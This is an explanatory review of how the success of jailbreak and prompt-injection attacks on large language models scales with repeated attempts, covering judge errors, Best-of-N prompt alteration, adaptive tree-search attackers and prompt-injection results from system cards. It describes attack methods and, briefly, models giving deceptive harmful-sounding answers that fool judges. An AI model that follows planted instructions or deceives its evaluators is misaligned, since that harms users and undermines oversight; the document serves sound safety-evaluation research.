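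Panels of judges are cheaper than human reviewers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used five judges from different companies and required four to agree. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the share of attacks counted as successful was 10.4% with one vote required, 5.8% with four and 1.4% with all five. The last figure depends heavily on one strict judge, which confirmed 20% of the cases it reviewed, while the other four confirmed between 58% and 67%.

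Requiring judges to agree removes fewer errors than it would if they erred independently. In Biroli's audit, independent errors would have given the pair a joint false positive rate of about 0.002%, but the audit implies a rate roughly seven times as high. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found requests on which almost all the judges agreed with one another and consistently disagreed with the human labels. Some of those labels may be wrong, but judges with similar training probably also make some of the same mistakes.

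### Flagged answers and useful answers

An answer can be correctly flagged and still not help anyone do harm. In the 100-draw test by Nguyen and colleagues, every request had at least one answer that a keyword judge counted as a success, but some of those answers were incoherent text with a few relevant words. They also tested an attack that translates requests into other languages. The keyword judge counted 96% of cases as successes, while a language model that graded the content counted 2.7%. For one of the models tested, 31 of 50 answers just translated the request back into English.

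Better judges grade the content, but many do not check whether it is true. Nguyen and colleagues used grading instructions from StrongREJECT, which score an answer on whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is, so wrong instructions can get full marks if they are confident and detailed. Angell and colleagues used a judge whose instructions do mention correctness, but it is a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters and is unlikely to check technical instructions reliably. Human labels can have the same limitation. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labelers counted malicious code as harmful even if it would not run, because they were grading the model's willingness to comply.

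There is less evidence on whether the answers are accurate than on whether models comply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* summarizes work by Mei and colleagues (2024) and Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that a large fraction of supposed successes contained invented or practically useless instructions. It also cites Panfilov and colleagues (2025), who found that models sometimes give deceptive answers that sound harmful and fool the judges. By contrast, Hughes and colleagues judged that most of their successful attacks produced comprehensive answers, although they also counted incomplete answers as successes.

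How much accuracy matters depends on the request. A recipe is dangerous only if it works, whereas a threatening letter is harmful as written. For technical requests, p better describes how often a model tries to help than how often it succeeds.

### What a stricter threshold changes

Angell and colleagues use a threshold of 0.75, which corresponds to a grade of 4 on the judge's underlying scale of 1 to 5. The instructions describe a 4 as partial assistance, and only a 5 means the answer fully satisfies the request.

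A stricter threshold lowers p, but the probability of at least one flagged completion changes little if N times the new rate is still large. This happened in Biroli's second, larger run on the same model, with 30,000 completions for each of 400 requests. Requiring both judges to agree cut the share of flagged completions from 4.4% to 0.12%, a factor of 37, but the number of requests with at least one flagged completion fell only from 400 to 377.

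The choice of judge matters much more with fewer draws. In a test by Nguyen and colleagues that used 100 draws per request, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% when judged by keywords, 80% when judged by a trained classifier and 50% when judged by the language model that graded content.

Under a stricter definition of harm, an attacker often needs more draws but can still succeed. If the model lacks the knowledge to answer a request, however, its rate of fully correct answers may be so close to zero that no realistic number of draws would produce one.

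### Unsafe answers that judges miss

Judges also miss harmful completions, which hides risk. In Biroli's audit, 3 of 96 completions that neither judge had flagged were harmful. At that rate, the 3.8 million unflagged completions would include about 119,000 harmful ones, compared with about 29,000 that at least one judge caught. The sample is small, but even the low end of its 95% interval gives about 41,000. Many of the missed completions may be only mildly harmful, since the reviewers counted partial and degraded content.

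The two kinds of error can also cancel out. By the human standard, about 3.7% of all the completions were harmful, close to the 4.4% that Granite Guardian flagged. But the judge raised about 149,000 false alarms and missed about 124,000 harmful completions, so an accurate total does not show that a judge labels individual answers well.

If a judge has no false positives and catches half of all unsafe completions, the measured rate is p/2, and a tester needs twice as many draws to reach the same at-least-one probability. The lower rate matters little once N is large enough for the probability to be near 1. But if the judge never recognizes one kind of harmful answer, more draws will not reveal that kind. Franco found that roughly a fifth of confirmed successes opened with a refusal or a defensive or educational framing and then supplied the requested content. A judge that searches for refusal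 phrases would mark many of these as safe.

Reviewing flagged answers doesn't reveal the harmful answers that the judge missed. Franco's panel saw only answers that a first judge had flagged, and *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* corrects only for false positives. Finding misses requires people to read a random sample of the unflagged answers, and the sample has to be large when harmful ones are rare. If one unflagged answer in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 100 has only about a 1% chance of including one.

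## Do frontier models tested with many attempts follow the formula?

If a tester publishes success rates at several numbers of attempts, anyone can check the formula by using the single-attempt rate as p and comparing the result with the rate measured at N attempts. In published tests of leading commercial models, the measured rate is usually lower than this prediction, and sometimes far lower. These gaps are evidence against using one average rate for every request and every attempt, not against the formula itself.

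### Ten thousand altered prompts

The best-known test of this kind is Best-of-N Jailbreaking, which Hughes and colleagues published in December 2024. They randomly altered 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, keeping them understandable, and sent each model up to 10,000 altered versions of each request at temperature 1. The models were among the best available then and are now several generations old.

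A single unaltered request almost never worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one of 159 (0.6%), and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. With 10,000 altered versions of each request, the success rate (ASR@N) was 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. After 100 attempts, the rate was already 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for GPT-4o, and the GPT-4o run cost about $9.

No single success rate per attempt fits these figures. If every request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same rate, success on 41% of requests within 100 attempts would imply a rate of about 0.53% per attempt, and 10,000 attempts would then succeed on practically every request. They actually succeeded on 78%, which implies a rate of 0.015% per attempt. At that rate, 100 attempts would succeed on only 1.5% of requests.

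Hughes and colleagues found a different curve that fits well. They plotted the negative logarithm of ASR@N against N, with both axes logarithmic, and for many models the points fell close to a straight line. On such axes a straight line is a power law:

-log(ASR@N) = a N^(-b).

The left side is zero when the attack succeeds on every request, and it grows as the success rate falls. If every request had the same chance p of success per attempt, the left side would shrink exponentially with N, and the plotted line would bend sharply downward once N passed 1/p. The measured line hardly bends for most models, although GPT-4o's curves down slightly. The slope b is similar for many models, while a varies a lot.

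The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a b of about 0.28, which means that ten times as many attempts cut -log(ASR@N) roughly in half. If this trend continued, it would take about 3 million attempts per request to raise the success rate from 78% to 95%. If every attempt on every request had the same 0.53% chance of success, about 570 attempts per request would reach 95%.

### What altering the prompt adds

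To see how much the alterations mattered, Hughes and colleagues also sent the original requests 500 times each, unchanged, at temperature 1. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the altered prompts reached 24% in 500 attempts, about 3.5 times the rate for unchanged ones. The paper gives 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are 22 times and 3.5 times the rates without alterations. (These two results may be the wrong way round. Lines through the results at 100 and 10,000 attempts give about 69% for GPT-4o and 56% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

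Repeating an unchanged request at temperature 0 gained an attacker almost nothing, but altering the prompt still worked. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the attack success rate by 0.7% for Claude 3 Opus and 27.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Removing randomness from decoding therefore gives limited protection, because an attacker can reintroduce it by varying the prompt.

Some altered prompts produced harmful answers much more often than others. Hughes and colleagues took prompts that had succeeded once and sent each another 100 times at temperature 1. The average share of harmful answers ranged from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Prompts chosen this way are not typical, but their rates are far above what a random alteration usually achieves.

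The formula should still hold for each request separately despite this variation. Each attempt used a fresh random alteration, chosen without regard to earlier results, so every attempt on a given request had the same chance of success, equal to the average over all possible alterations. The shortfall across the whole test set must therefore come mainly from differences between requests, which slow the growth of ASR@N. Some requests were consistently harder than others. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts they took, the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8.

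A better starting prompt can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, combining the random alterations with another known attack cut the attempts needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274. The other attack alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests.

### A different kind of unsafe completion

Most of the recent results reported for several numbers of attempts concern prompt injection and come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will follow them.

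A harmful request comes from the user, whereas in a prompt injection an attacker plants an instruction that makes the user the victim and may look innocent. Forwarding a document, for example, is an ordinary task that becomes unsafe only because an attacker asked for it. A model could refuse every request for weapon instructions and still follow a planted instruction like this, so the two kinds of failure can have very different rates in the same model.

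The unit in these results is a scenario, such as an agent handling email, rather than a harmful request. The N attempts are usually N different attacks on that scenario, so the per-attempt rate depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the model. Judging is often easier, though. In Anthropic's browser tests, for example, a program checks whether the agent carried out the planted instruction, which should reduce the judging errors that affect tests of harmful answers.

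N can also grow without further work by the attacker, since many agents may read the same poisoned page.

### What the Opus 4.5 figures measured

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on this model, which Anthropic released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. With p = 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% for 100, which is far too high.

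The numbers come from Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. It uses attacks that expert testers developed against leading models and that Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. The article presents the figures as prompt injection results, but they probably cover other kinds of attack too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 has two ART charts. One covers only indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside data. The other also includes jailbreaks and direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, and shows higher success rates.

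The press figures most likely come from the combined chart. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives a success rate of 16.5% at 100 attempts for indirect attacks alone against Opus 4.5. Gray Swan and Anthropic had corrected some grading errors in the meantime, but corrections alone are unlikely to have brought the rate down from 63%. The combined chart mixes attacks with different success rates, so a single p is a poor summary of its figures.

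### Predicted and measured rates

The other system cards allow more comparisons. The Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, also from Gray Swan and its partners, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. In the computer-use test, the agent operates a graphical interface. The browser test is Anthropic's own.

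Each prediction in the table is 1-(1-p)^N, where p is the per-attempt rate. The Opus 4.6 row uses that model's 2026 system card, and the rows below it use Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. The models in all of these rows used extended thinking, and the Claude models ran without Anthropic's additional safeguards.

| Test and model | Attempts | Rate per attempt | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
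| ART, Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
| ART, Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.6 | 200 | 17.8% | over 99.99% | 78.6% |
| IPI, Opus 5 | 15 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| IPI, Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| IPI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.03% | over 99.99% | 57.5% |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 32.5% |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 200 | 0.54% | 66% | 7.1% |
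| Browser, Opus 5 | 10 | 3.70% | 31% | 8.5% |
| Browser, Sonnet 5 | 10 | 0.93% | 8.9% | 7.0% |

The measured rate is below the prediction in every row. Some of the gaps are small, notably for Opus 5 on the IPI benchmark, where a printed 0.2% could be 0.15% to 0.25% before rounding, giving predictions between 2.2% and 3.7%. The near-agreement is weak evidence for the formula's premises because, when p is low and attempts are few, the prediction is close to Np and moderate differences between scenarios barely change the result.

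Chance cannot explain the large gaps. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 is 11 of 14 scenarios, so all 200 attempts failed in the other three. If each attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, the probability of 200 straight failures in any given one of them would be about 1 in 10^17.

The Opus 5 result for computer use is the clearest case. The attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in total, and about 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario. If 15 successes were spread at random across the scenarios, they would all fall in the same one about once in 11 quadrillion tries. The average success rate was 0.54%, but the rate was about 7.5% in that one scenario and zero in the other 13.

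In the browser test, the formula fits the results for Sonnet 5 but not for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 had about 12 successful attacks spread over 9 of the 129 scenarios, and the formula's prediction is nearly right. Opus 5 had about 48, but they fell in only 11 scenarios. Its attack success rate per attempt was four times that of Sonnet 5, but the share of scenarios with a successful attack was only slightly higher.

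### A lower rate per attempt may not help at large N

In the computer-use test in the Opus 4.6 card, the attack success rate per attempt fell from 28.0% for Opus 4.5 to 17.8% for Opus 4.6, but at 200 attempts it was 78.6% for both. Sonnet 4.5 had a rate per attempt of 41.8% with extended thinking and 19.0% without it, and at 200 attempts the rate was 92.9% either way. A model with a much lower single-attempt rate might therefore be no safer against a persistent attacker.

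Additional safeguards lowered both the rate per attempt and the success rate over many attempts. For Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, they cut the rate per attempt by nearly half, from 17.8% to 9.7%, but the success rate at 200 attempts by just over a quarter, from 78.6% to 57.1%. For Opus 5 in the coding test, a detector that scans incoming material for planted instructions cut both by about two thirds, the rate per attempt from 0.56% to 0.18% and the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 13 of 40 to 4.

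Some of these changes are noise, because there are so few scenarios. When Anthropic added the same detector to Mythos 5 in the coding test, the rate per attempt fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 8 to 11. The detector is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack.

A better attacker can change the results more than a better model does. In the original computer-use test, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger version of the attacker. The new version succeeded against the same model on 28.0% of attempts and in 78.6% of scenarios. The original result was accurate for the old attacker but was little help in predicting how often the new one would succeed.

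### Why the gap does not reveal which premise failed

The Shade attacker adapts over its 200 attempts, so there are two possible explanations for the 15 successes in one scenario. That scenario may be more vulnerable than the others, in which case p is not constant across scenarios. Or the attacker may have found one attack that worked and then made small variations on it, in which case the attempts are not independent. Either explanation would produce the same totals in the system card.

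Adaptation can also make a prediction based on the first attempt too low, because an attacker who learns from failures may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. The Opus 5 card reports the success rate across all attempts, early and late. This makes an underestimate less likely, but it means that the "rate per attempt" in the coding, computer-use and browser rows is not the success rate of someone who tries once.

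The results also depend on how the attacker prepared. For the coding test, Gray Swan's tool was refined on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models, and Anthropic then used the resulting attacker on the new models. A new model could therefore do well partly because its weaknesses differ from earlier models' weaknesses. In the computer-use test, the attacker optimized its attacks directly against the test cases. Anthropic describes these conditions as deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers risk detection with each attempt and seldom know the exact setup they are attacking.

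Best-of-N Jailbreaking is easier to interpret on this point, because its alterations were random and did not depend on earlier answers. The system cards cover newer models and more realistic tasks, but readers can't use them to distinguish unequal rates from dependent attempts. To make that possible, testers would need to publish the result of each attempt in order and repeat some attacks unchanged.

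### Newer models and other developers

Newer Claude models appear to be at least as resistant as Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the IPI benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, so the table doesn't cover its latest models.

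Comparable figures from other companies are scarce. In a 2026 comparison of safety documents, VentureBeat found that Anthropic showed how success rates rose with the number of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta showed no results by number of attempts. VentureBeat's earlier comparison of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 also found these figures only in Anthropic's documents.

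The main exception is the IPI benchmark, where Anthropic published results for its competitors. At 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%. The competitors' models ran on their public services, which may have included extra safeguards, so this difference in setup does not obviously favor Claude. But Anthropic chose which competitor results to publish and is the only source for them here. It also warns that its figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because testers had used that model to develop the attacks.

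### When an attacking model rewrites the prompt

Automated attackers can also adapt their requests for harmful answers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* first tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a revision added Fable 5.1. Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, with an uncensored open model as the attacker. The success rates below count only answers that at least four of the five judges confirmed.

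The most successful method was a tree search. The attacking model wrote several versions of a request, dropped the weak ones and developed the others further, for up to three steps. It succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. A single persuasive rewording, with no feedback from the target, succeeded on 3.0%, 0.4% and 7.6% respectively. Fixed disguises that did not adapt to the model worked on at most 0.2% of attempts. (The attacker for Fable 5.1 was a newer model than the one for the other two, which may account for part of the difference between the Fable versions.)

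In the tree search, just over half of the successes came at the first step (247 of 477 against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1). The exact shares are uncertain because these totals don't match the confirmed counts elsewhere in the study, which are 393 and 685.

The later steps added roughly half as many successes as the formula predicts for a constant success rate at each step, even though the attacker could learn from the refusals. The first step succeeded on about 3.2% of requests to Fable 5. At that rate, the next two steps would have added about 470 successes, but they added 230. For Fable 5.1, the formula predicts about 680, and the actual number was 306. The shortfall per prompt is probably larger, because a branching search usually tries more prompts at later steps.

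The yield had dropped sharply by the third step, which supports Franco's conclusion that extra steps gain the attacker little. But that conclusion understates the combined effect of the steps after the first. A test that stopped after one step would have missed almost half of the requests that the full search could break.

Part of the slowdown may come from requests that never get a reply. Fable 5 returned an empty response to about 44% of the attempts in the tree search and the single persuasive rewordings combined, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. An empty response cannot be harmful, so if certain requests always trigger one, their p is zero for that attacker and more attempts on them cannot succeed. Among attempts that did get a reply, the tree search succeeded at almost the same rate on both models, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

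Three steps are also very few compared with the 10,000 attempts in Best-of-N Jailbreaking. Another method in the study allowed up to 12 rounds of rewriting in eight parallel streams, and its successes against Opus 4.8 were also concentrated in the first two rounds. The study therefore shows that the easiest requests succeed early, but it does not establish that the remaining 90% or so would still fail after thousands of attempts.

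## Why does risk over many prompts grow more slowly than the average rate suggests?

Using the average rate as p in 1-(1-p)^N overestimates ASR@N whenever some requests are more likely than others to produce an unsafe completion. Once a request has produced one, further draws on it add nothing to ASR@N, and the remaining requests tend to be those with the lowest rates. The overestimate follows from arithmetic, but researchers disagree about the shape of the ASR@N curve at large N, and no finite test can show whether it climbs to 100%.

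### Averaging rates and averaging risks

Suppose half the requests in a test set have p = 0 and the other half have p = 2%, for an average of 1%. With N = 100, putting 1% into the formula gives 63%. But the first half never produce an unsafe completion, and each request in the second half produces at least one within 100 draws with probability 1-0.98^100, or about 87%. ASR@100 is therefore half of that, about 43%. More draws bring the rate closer to 50% but never above it.

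The general result is Jensen's inequality, which concerns concave functions, those whose graphs bend downward. The average of a concave function's values is never higher than its value at the average. As a function of p, 1-(1-p)^N is concave: at N = 100, raising p from 0 to 2% adds 87 percentage points of risk, and raising it from 2% to 4% adds only 12. (Formally, the second derivative is -N(N-1)(1-p)^(N-2), which is negative for N of at least 2 and p below 1.) So

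average of [1-(1-p)^N] ≤ 1-(1-average p)^N,

with equality only if N = 1 or every request has the same rate.

When N times each rate is small, the gap between the two sides is roughly N(N-1)/2 times the variance of the rates. In the example the variance is 0.0001, so the estimated gap at N = 10 is 0.45 percentage points, close to the exact gap of 0.41. At N = 100 the exact gap is 20 points. The small gap at low N helps explain why the formula came close in some of the prompt injection tests with few attempts.

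Testers can correct for this by applying the formula to each request and then averaging the results. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) similarly note that, for AI agents that attempt a task several times, applying the formula to a pooled success rate generally gives a different quantity from this average.

The difference can be large. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, predicted how often language models would solve mathematics problems within a limit of 512 tokens. When they put their predicted single-attempt rates into the formula, it gave an average chance of 90.1% of at least one success in ten attempts. The measured figure was 51.4%. Allowing the true rates to vary around the predictions, and also correcting the predictions' average level, lowered the forecast to 52.1%. Because both changes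 were made, unequal rates account for only part of the gap.

Jensen's inequality gives this result only when all N draws go to the same request. If each draw goes to a new random request, each has a 1% chance of being unsafe in the example above, and the chance of at least one unsafe completion in 100 draws is the full 63%. If 50 draws go to each half of the requests, the chance is slightly higher, at 63.6%. The average rate is therefore a reasonable guide to the risk in mixed traffic, where one failure anywhere counts, but a poor guide to the share of requests that a persistent attacker can break. An attacker who would accept an answer to any of the requests is more likely to succeed by switching between them than by picking one at random and repeating it.

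### A smooth spread of rates

Rates vary smoothly across real requests, and a common way to describe this spread is the Beta distribution. It covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β, with mean α/(α+β). *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan et al., 2025) uses it to predict success over many attempts, and Feng and colleagues base their forecasts of attack success on it.

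The share of requests still unbroken after N draws can be worked out in four steps.

1. A request with rate p is unbroken after N draws with probability (1-p)^N.
2. The Beta density at p is p^(α-1) (1-p)^(β-1) / B(α, β), where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1.
3. Multiplying the two gives p^(α-1) (1-p)^(β+N-1) / B(α, β). This has the same form as before, with β+N in place of β, so integrating over all p gives B(α, β+N) / B(α, β).
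4. B(α, β) equals Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α+β), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to numbers that are not whole. The unbroken share is therefore [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)]. For large N, the second bracket is close to N^(-α).

So the unbroken share falls roughly as a power law, proportional to N^(-α). With α = 0.5, a hundred times as many draws cut the share by a factor of ten. If every request had the same rate, the same increase in draws would raise the share to the hundredth power, reducing 37% to about 10^-44.

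The table compares ASR@N for three sets of requests that all have an average rate of 1%.

| Draws per request | Every request at 1% | Half at 0, half at 2% | Beta(0.5, 49.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% | 42.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 50.0% | 78.3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 50.0% | 99.3% |

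At 100 draws the last two columns are almost the same, although one curve has nearly stopped rising and the other will keep rising toward 100%. A tester who took only 100 draws would have little chance of distinguishing the two curves by ASR@N alone.

The power law comes from the requests with very low rates. After N draws, most requests with rates well above 1/N have produced at least one unsafe completion, and most with rates well below 1/N have not. Under Beta(0.5, 49.5), about 8% of requests have rates below 1 in 10,000, and 7% still have no unsafe completion after 10,000 draws. About 0.8% have rates below 1 in a million, and 0.7% still have none after a million draws.

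The average rate of the surviving requests also falls, to α/(α+β+N) after N draws. It starts at 1% and drops to 0.33% after 100 draws and about 0.005% after 10,000. The average falls because the requests that are easier to break leave the group, not because any individual request becomes harder to break.

### How exponentials add up to a power law

In Best-of-N Jailbreaking, Hughes and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of ASR@N fell roughly as a power law in N. Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain this, because the formula 1-(1-p)^N implies a much faster, exponential fall for any single request.

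In the Best-of-N data on 159 HarmBench requests and in results from small models attempting 128 mathematics problems, the measured curve for each individual request fell exponentially. The power law appeared only after averaging over requests, so it had to come from how the rates were distributed across them.

Their two theorems show which part of the distribution matters. The density of rates gives the relative number of requests at each p.

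- **From rates to risk.** If the density near p = 0 is approximately C p^(b-1), for some positive C and b, then for large N, -log(ASR@N) is approximately C Γ(b) N^(-b).
- **From risk to rates.** If -log(ASR@N) is approximately A N^(-b) for large N, then, under mild regularity conditions, the density near p = 0 must be approximately (A/Γ(b)) p^(b-1).

When ASR@N is close to 100%, -log(ASR@N) is nearly equal to the unbroken share, so the Beta result is a case of the first theorem with b = α. The rest of the distribution does not affect the exponent. For example, a uniform distribution from zero to any maximum gives N^(-1).

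The second theorem gives a rough way to interpret the published curves. The two success rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, gave an exponent b of about 0.28. If that exponent held for larger N, the share of requests with per-attempt success rates below a given level would only about halve each time the level fell tenfold. A large group of requests would then have rates too low for 10,000 attempts to reveal.

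But both theorems concern very large N, and those two measurements come from a range where many requests are still unbroken. At 41% success, the negative logarithm of the success rate is 0.89 and the unbroken share is 0.59, so the two can't yet be used interchangeably. Using the unbroken share instead of the logarithm gives an exponent of 0.21. A straight line over this range is therefore weaker evidence about the lowest rates than the theorems might suggest.

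Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the measured rates directly and found that a three-parameter Kumaraswamy distribution, a relative of the Beta distribution, fitted them well. The third parameter sets a maximum rate, which they needed because the highest single-attempt rate in most of their data sets was far below 1, for example 0.01 or 0.1.

Llama 3 8B was the exception, with a -log(ASR@N) that fell faster than any power law. The attack broke all 159 requests within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of nearly unbreakable requests slowed the average down. Each request's curve was still exponential, as it was for the other models.

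The theorems do not explain why rates cluster near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons: benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to pursue a result that looks like a power law. If they are right, the exponent partly reflects how people chose the requests. A model could have a different exponent on another test set without any change in its safety training.

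### A floor under the risk

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) argues that a strong attack can change the form of the curve. The study compared plain harmful requests with requests that included text from GCG or AutoDAN, two automated methods for finding text that makes a model comply. It calls this prompt injection, although here the attacker is the user. On plain requests, the probability that every attempt failed fell as a power law in the number of attempts. With the attack text added, it fell faster and approached an exponential.

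Their explanation is that the attack puts a floor under the risk. Let p_min be the lowest rate that any request in the population approaches. A request's chance of giving a safe completion can then be written as (1-p_min)(1-e), where e measures how far its rate lies above the floor. After N draws, its chance of being unbroken is

(1-p_min)^N × (1-e)^N.

The first factor is the same for every request. If the share of requests with e below a small value x is proportional to x^ν, the second factor averages out to a power law, for the same reason as before. The result is

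unbroken share ≈ C N^(-ν) (1-p_min)^N.

When p_min is zero, the last factor is 1, leaving a pure power law. For any larger p_min, the exponential eventually dominates. With a p_min of 0.1%, the exponential factor is 0.90 after 100 draws, 0.37 after 1,000, and about 0.00005 after 10,000. The curve therefore looks like a power law until N approaches 1/p_min and then drops steeply.

This mostly extends the earlier theory rather than contradicting it. Schaeffer and colleagues had already worked out one distribution whose lowest rate is above zero, and it gave an exponential divided by N, the same form with ν = 1.

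The experiments used Llama and OLMo models, with Mistral-7B as the judge. According to the abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, the main trends held for models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, for both attack methods and on both AdvBench and HarmBench. Under attack, Llama-3.2-3B departed clearly from a power law, but a stronger model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to one. They conclude that the curve's shape depends on the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training.

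A theoretical model supports the same account. It treats completions as strings of two symbols and borrows its mathematics from spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. Some groups of likely strings count as unsafe, and attack text acts like a magnetic field that pulls the sampler toward them. A weak field leaves some prompts almost perfectly safe, which gives a power law, while a strong field raises the risk for every prompt and gives an exponential. This proves that the mechanism can work in a simplified system, but only experiments can show whether it operates in a real language model.

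The experiments don't rule out other explanations. The formula with a floor has one more adjustable parameter than a power law, so it will always fit a bent curve at least as well. The judge could also create a floor, since a request's measured rate can't fall below the judge's false positive rate on that request. A constant false positive rate should bend the curves for plain requests too, and those looked straight over the range Halder and colleagues tested. But a judge might make more mistakes on the odd answers that attack text can provoke.

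### An exponent that keeps rising

Biroli rejects the fixed power law and interprets the exponential differently. In his model, each request has a protective barrier, and its rate falls exponentially with the barrier's height. The heights follow a bell curve across requests, so the logarithms of the rates do too, which makes the rates log-normal.

A log-normal distribution has fewer requests with extremely low rates than any power law would. Suppose the median rate is 1 in 1,000 and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of ten. Then 16% of requests have rates below 1 in 10,000, 2.3% below 1 in 100,000, 0.13% below 1 in a million and 0.003% below 1 in 10 million. Each tenfold drop in the rate cuts the share by a larger factor than the last, first 7, then 17, then 43. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, every tenfold drop would cut the share by a factor of 3.2.

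Over a short range of N, the unbroken share also looks like a power law, but its exponent rises slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N. The exponent rises more slowly when the rates are more widely spread. Log-normal rates could therefore produce a nearly straight line on a log-log plot between 100 and 10,000 attempts.

Biroli's main evidence comes from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in his comparison of judges and a 7-billion-parameter version. He altered the same 400 requests, which come from AdvBench, by adding random noise to the numbers that represent their words inside the model. He fitted his model to results from the first 100 altered versions of each request, with 300 completions per version, and compared its predictions with a separate run of 10,000 altered versions, each answered once. (Drawing several completions from one altered version raises a question about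 independence, which is a separate matter.)

For the 7-billion-parameter model, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, the measured exponent rose steadily.

| Attempts per request | Measured exponent | Exponent from Biroli's fit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

A rising exponent does not by itself rule out a power law. Under Beta(0.5, 49.5), the local exponent rises from 0.08 at 10 draws to 0.33 at 100 and 0.48 at 1,000, then levels off at 0.5. Biroli's measurements show no levelling off, which is evidence against a fixed exponent. However, they stop at a few thousand attempts, and the exponent could level off after that.

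Biroli's comparison of forecasts is stronger evidence. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, with the same model and judge, his predictions of the share of requests still unbroken were typically off by a factor of 1.07, compared with 1.7 for the Beta distribution and 1.6 for a fitted power law. The log-normal version also did better with Granite Guardian as judge and when both judges had to agree. To check that it had not just fitted the quirks of particular requests, he fitted it to a random half of the requests and predicted the other half. It again did better than the Beta distribution with the two stricter sets of labels.

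The comparison does not cover every distribution that gives a power law. Biroli's test used a Beta distribution that extends to rates of 100%, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had needed a version with an adjustable maximum. A more flexible distribution with a power-law tail might have done better.

The setting is also narrow. Biroli tested only open models with at most 9 billion parameters, ran 10,000 attempts on only two of them, and cut off completions at 96 tokens. He chose the amount of noise so that the typical request had a rate of about 1% to 5%, far above the rates in tests of unaltered requests. Adding noise inside a model requires access to its weights. A smaller test with scrambled characters, the kind of alteration that Hughes and colleagues used, gave the same general pattern with different parameter values.

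### Is the exponential in the model or in the test set?

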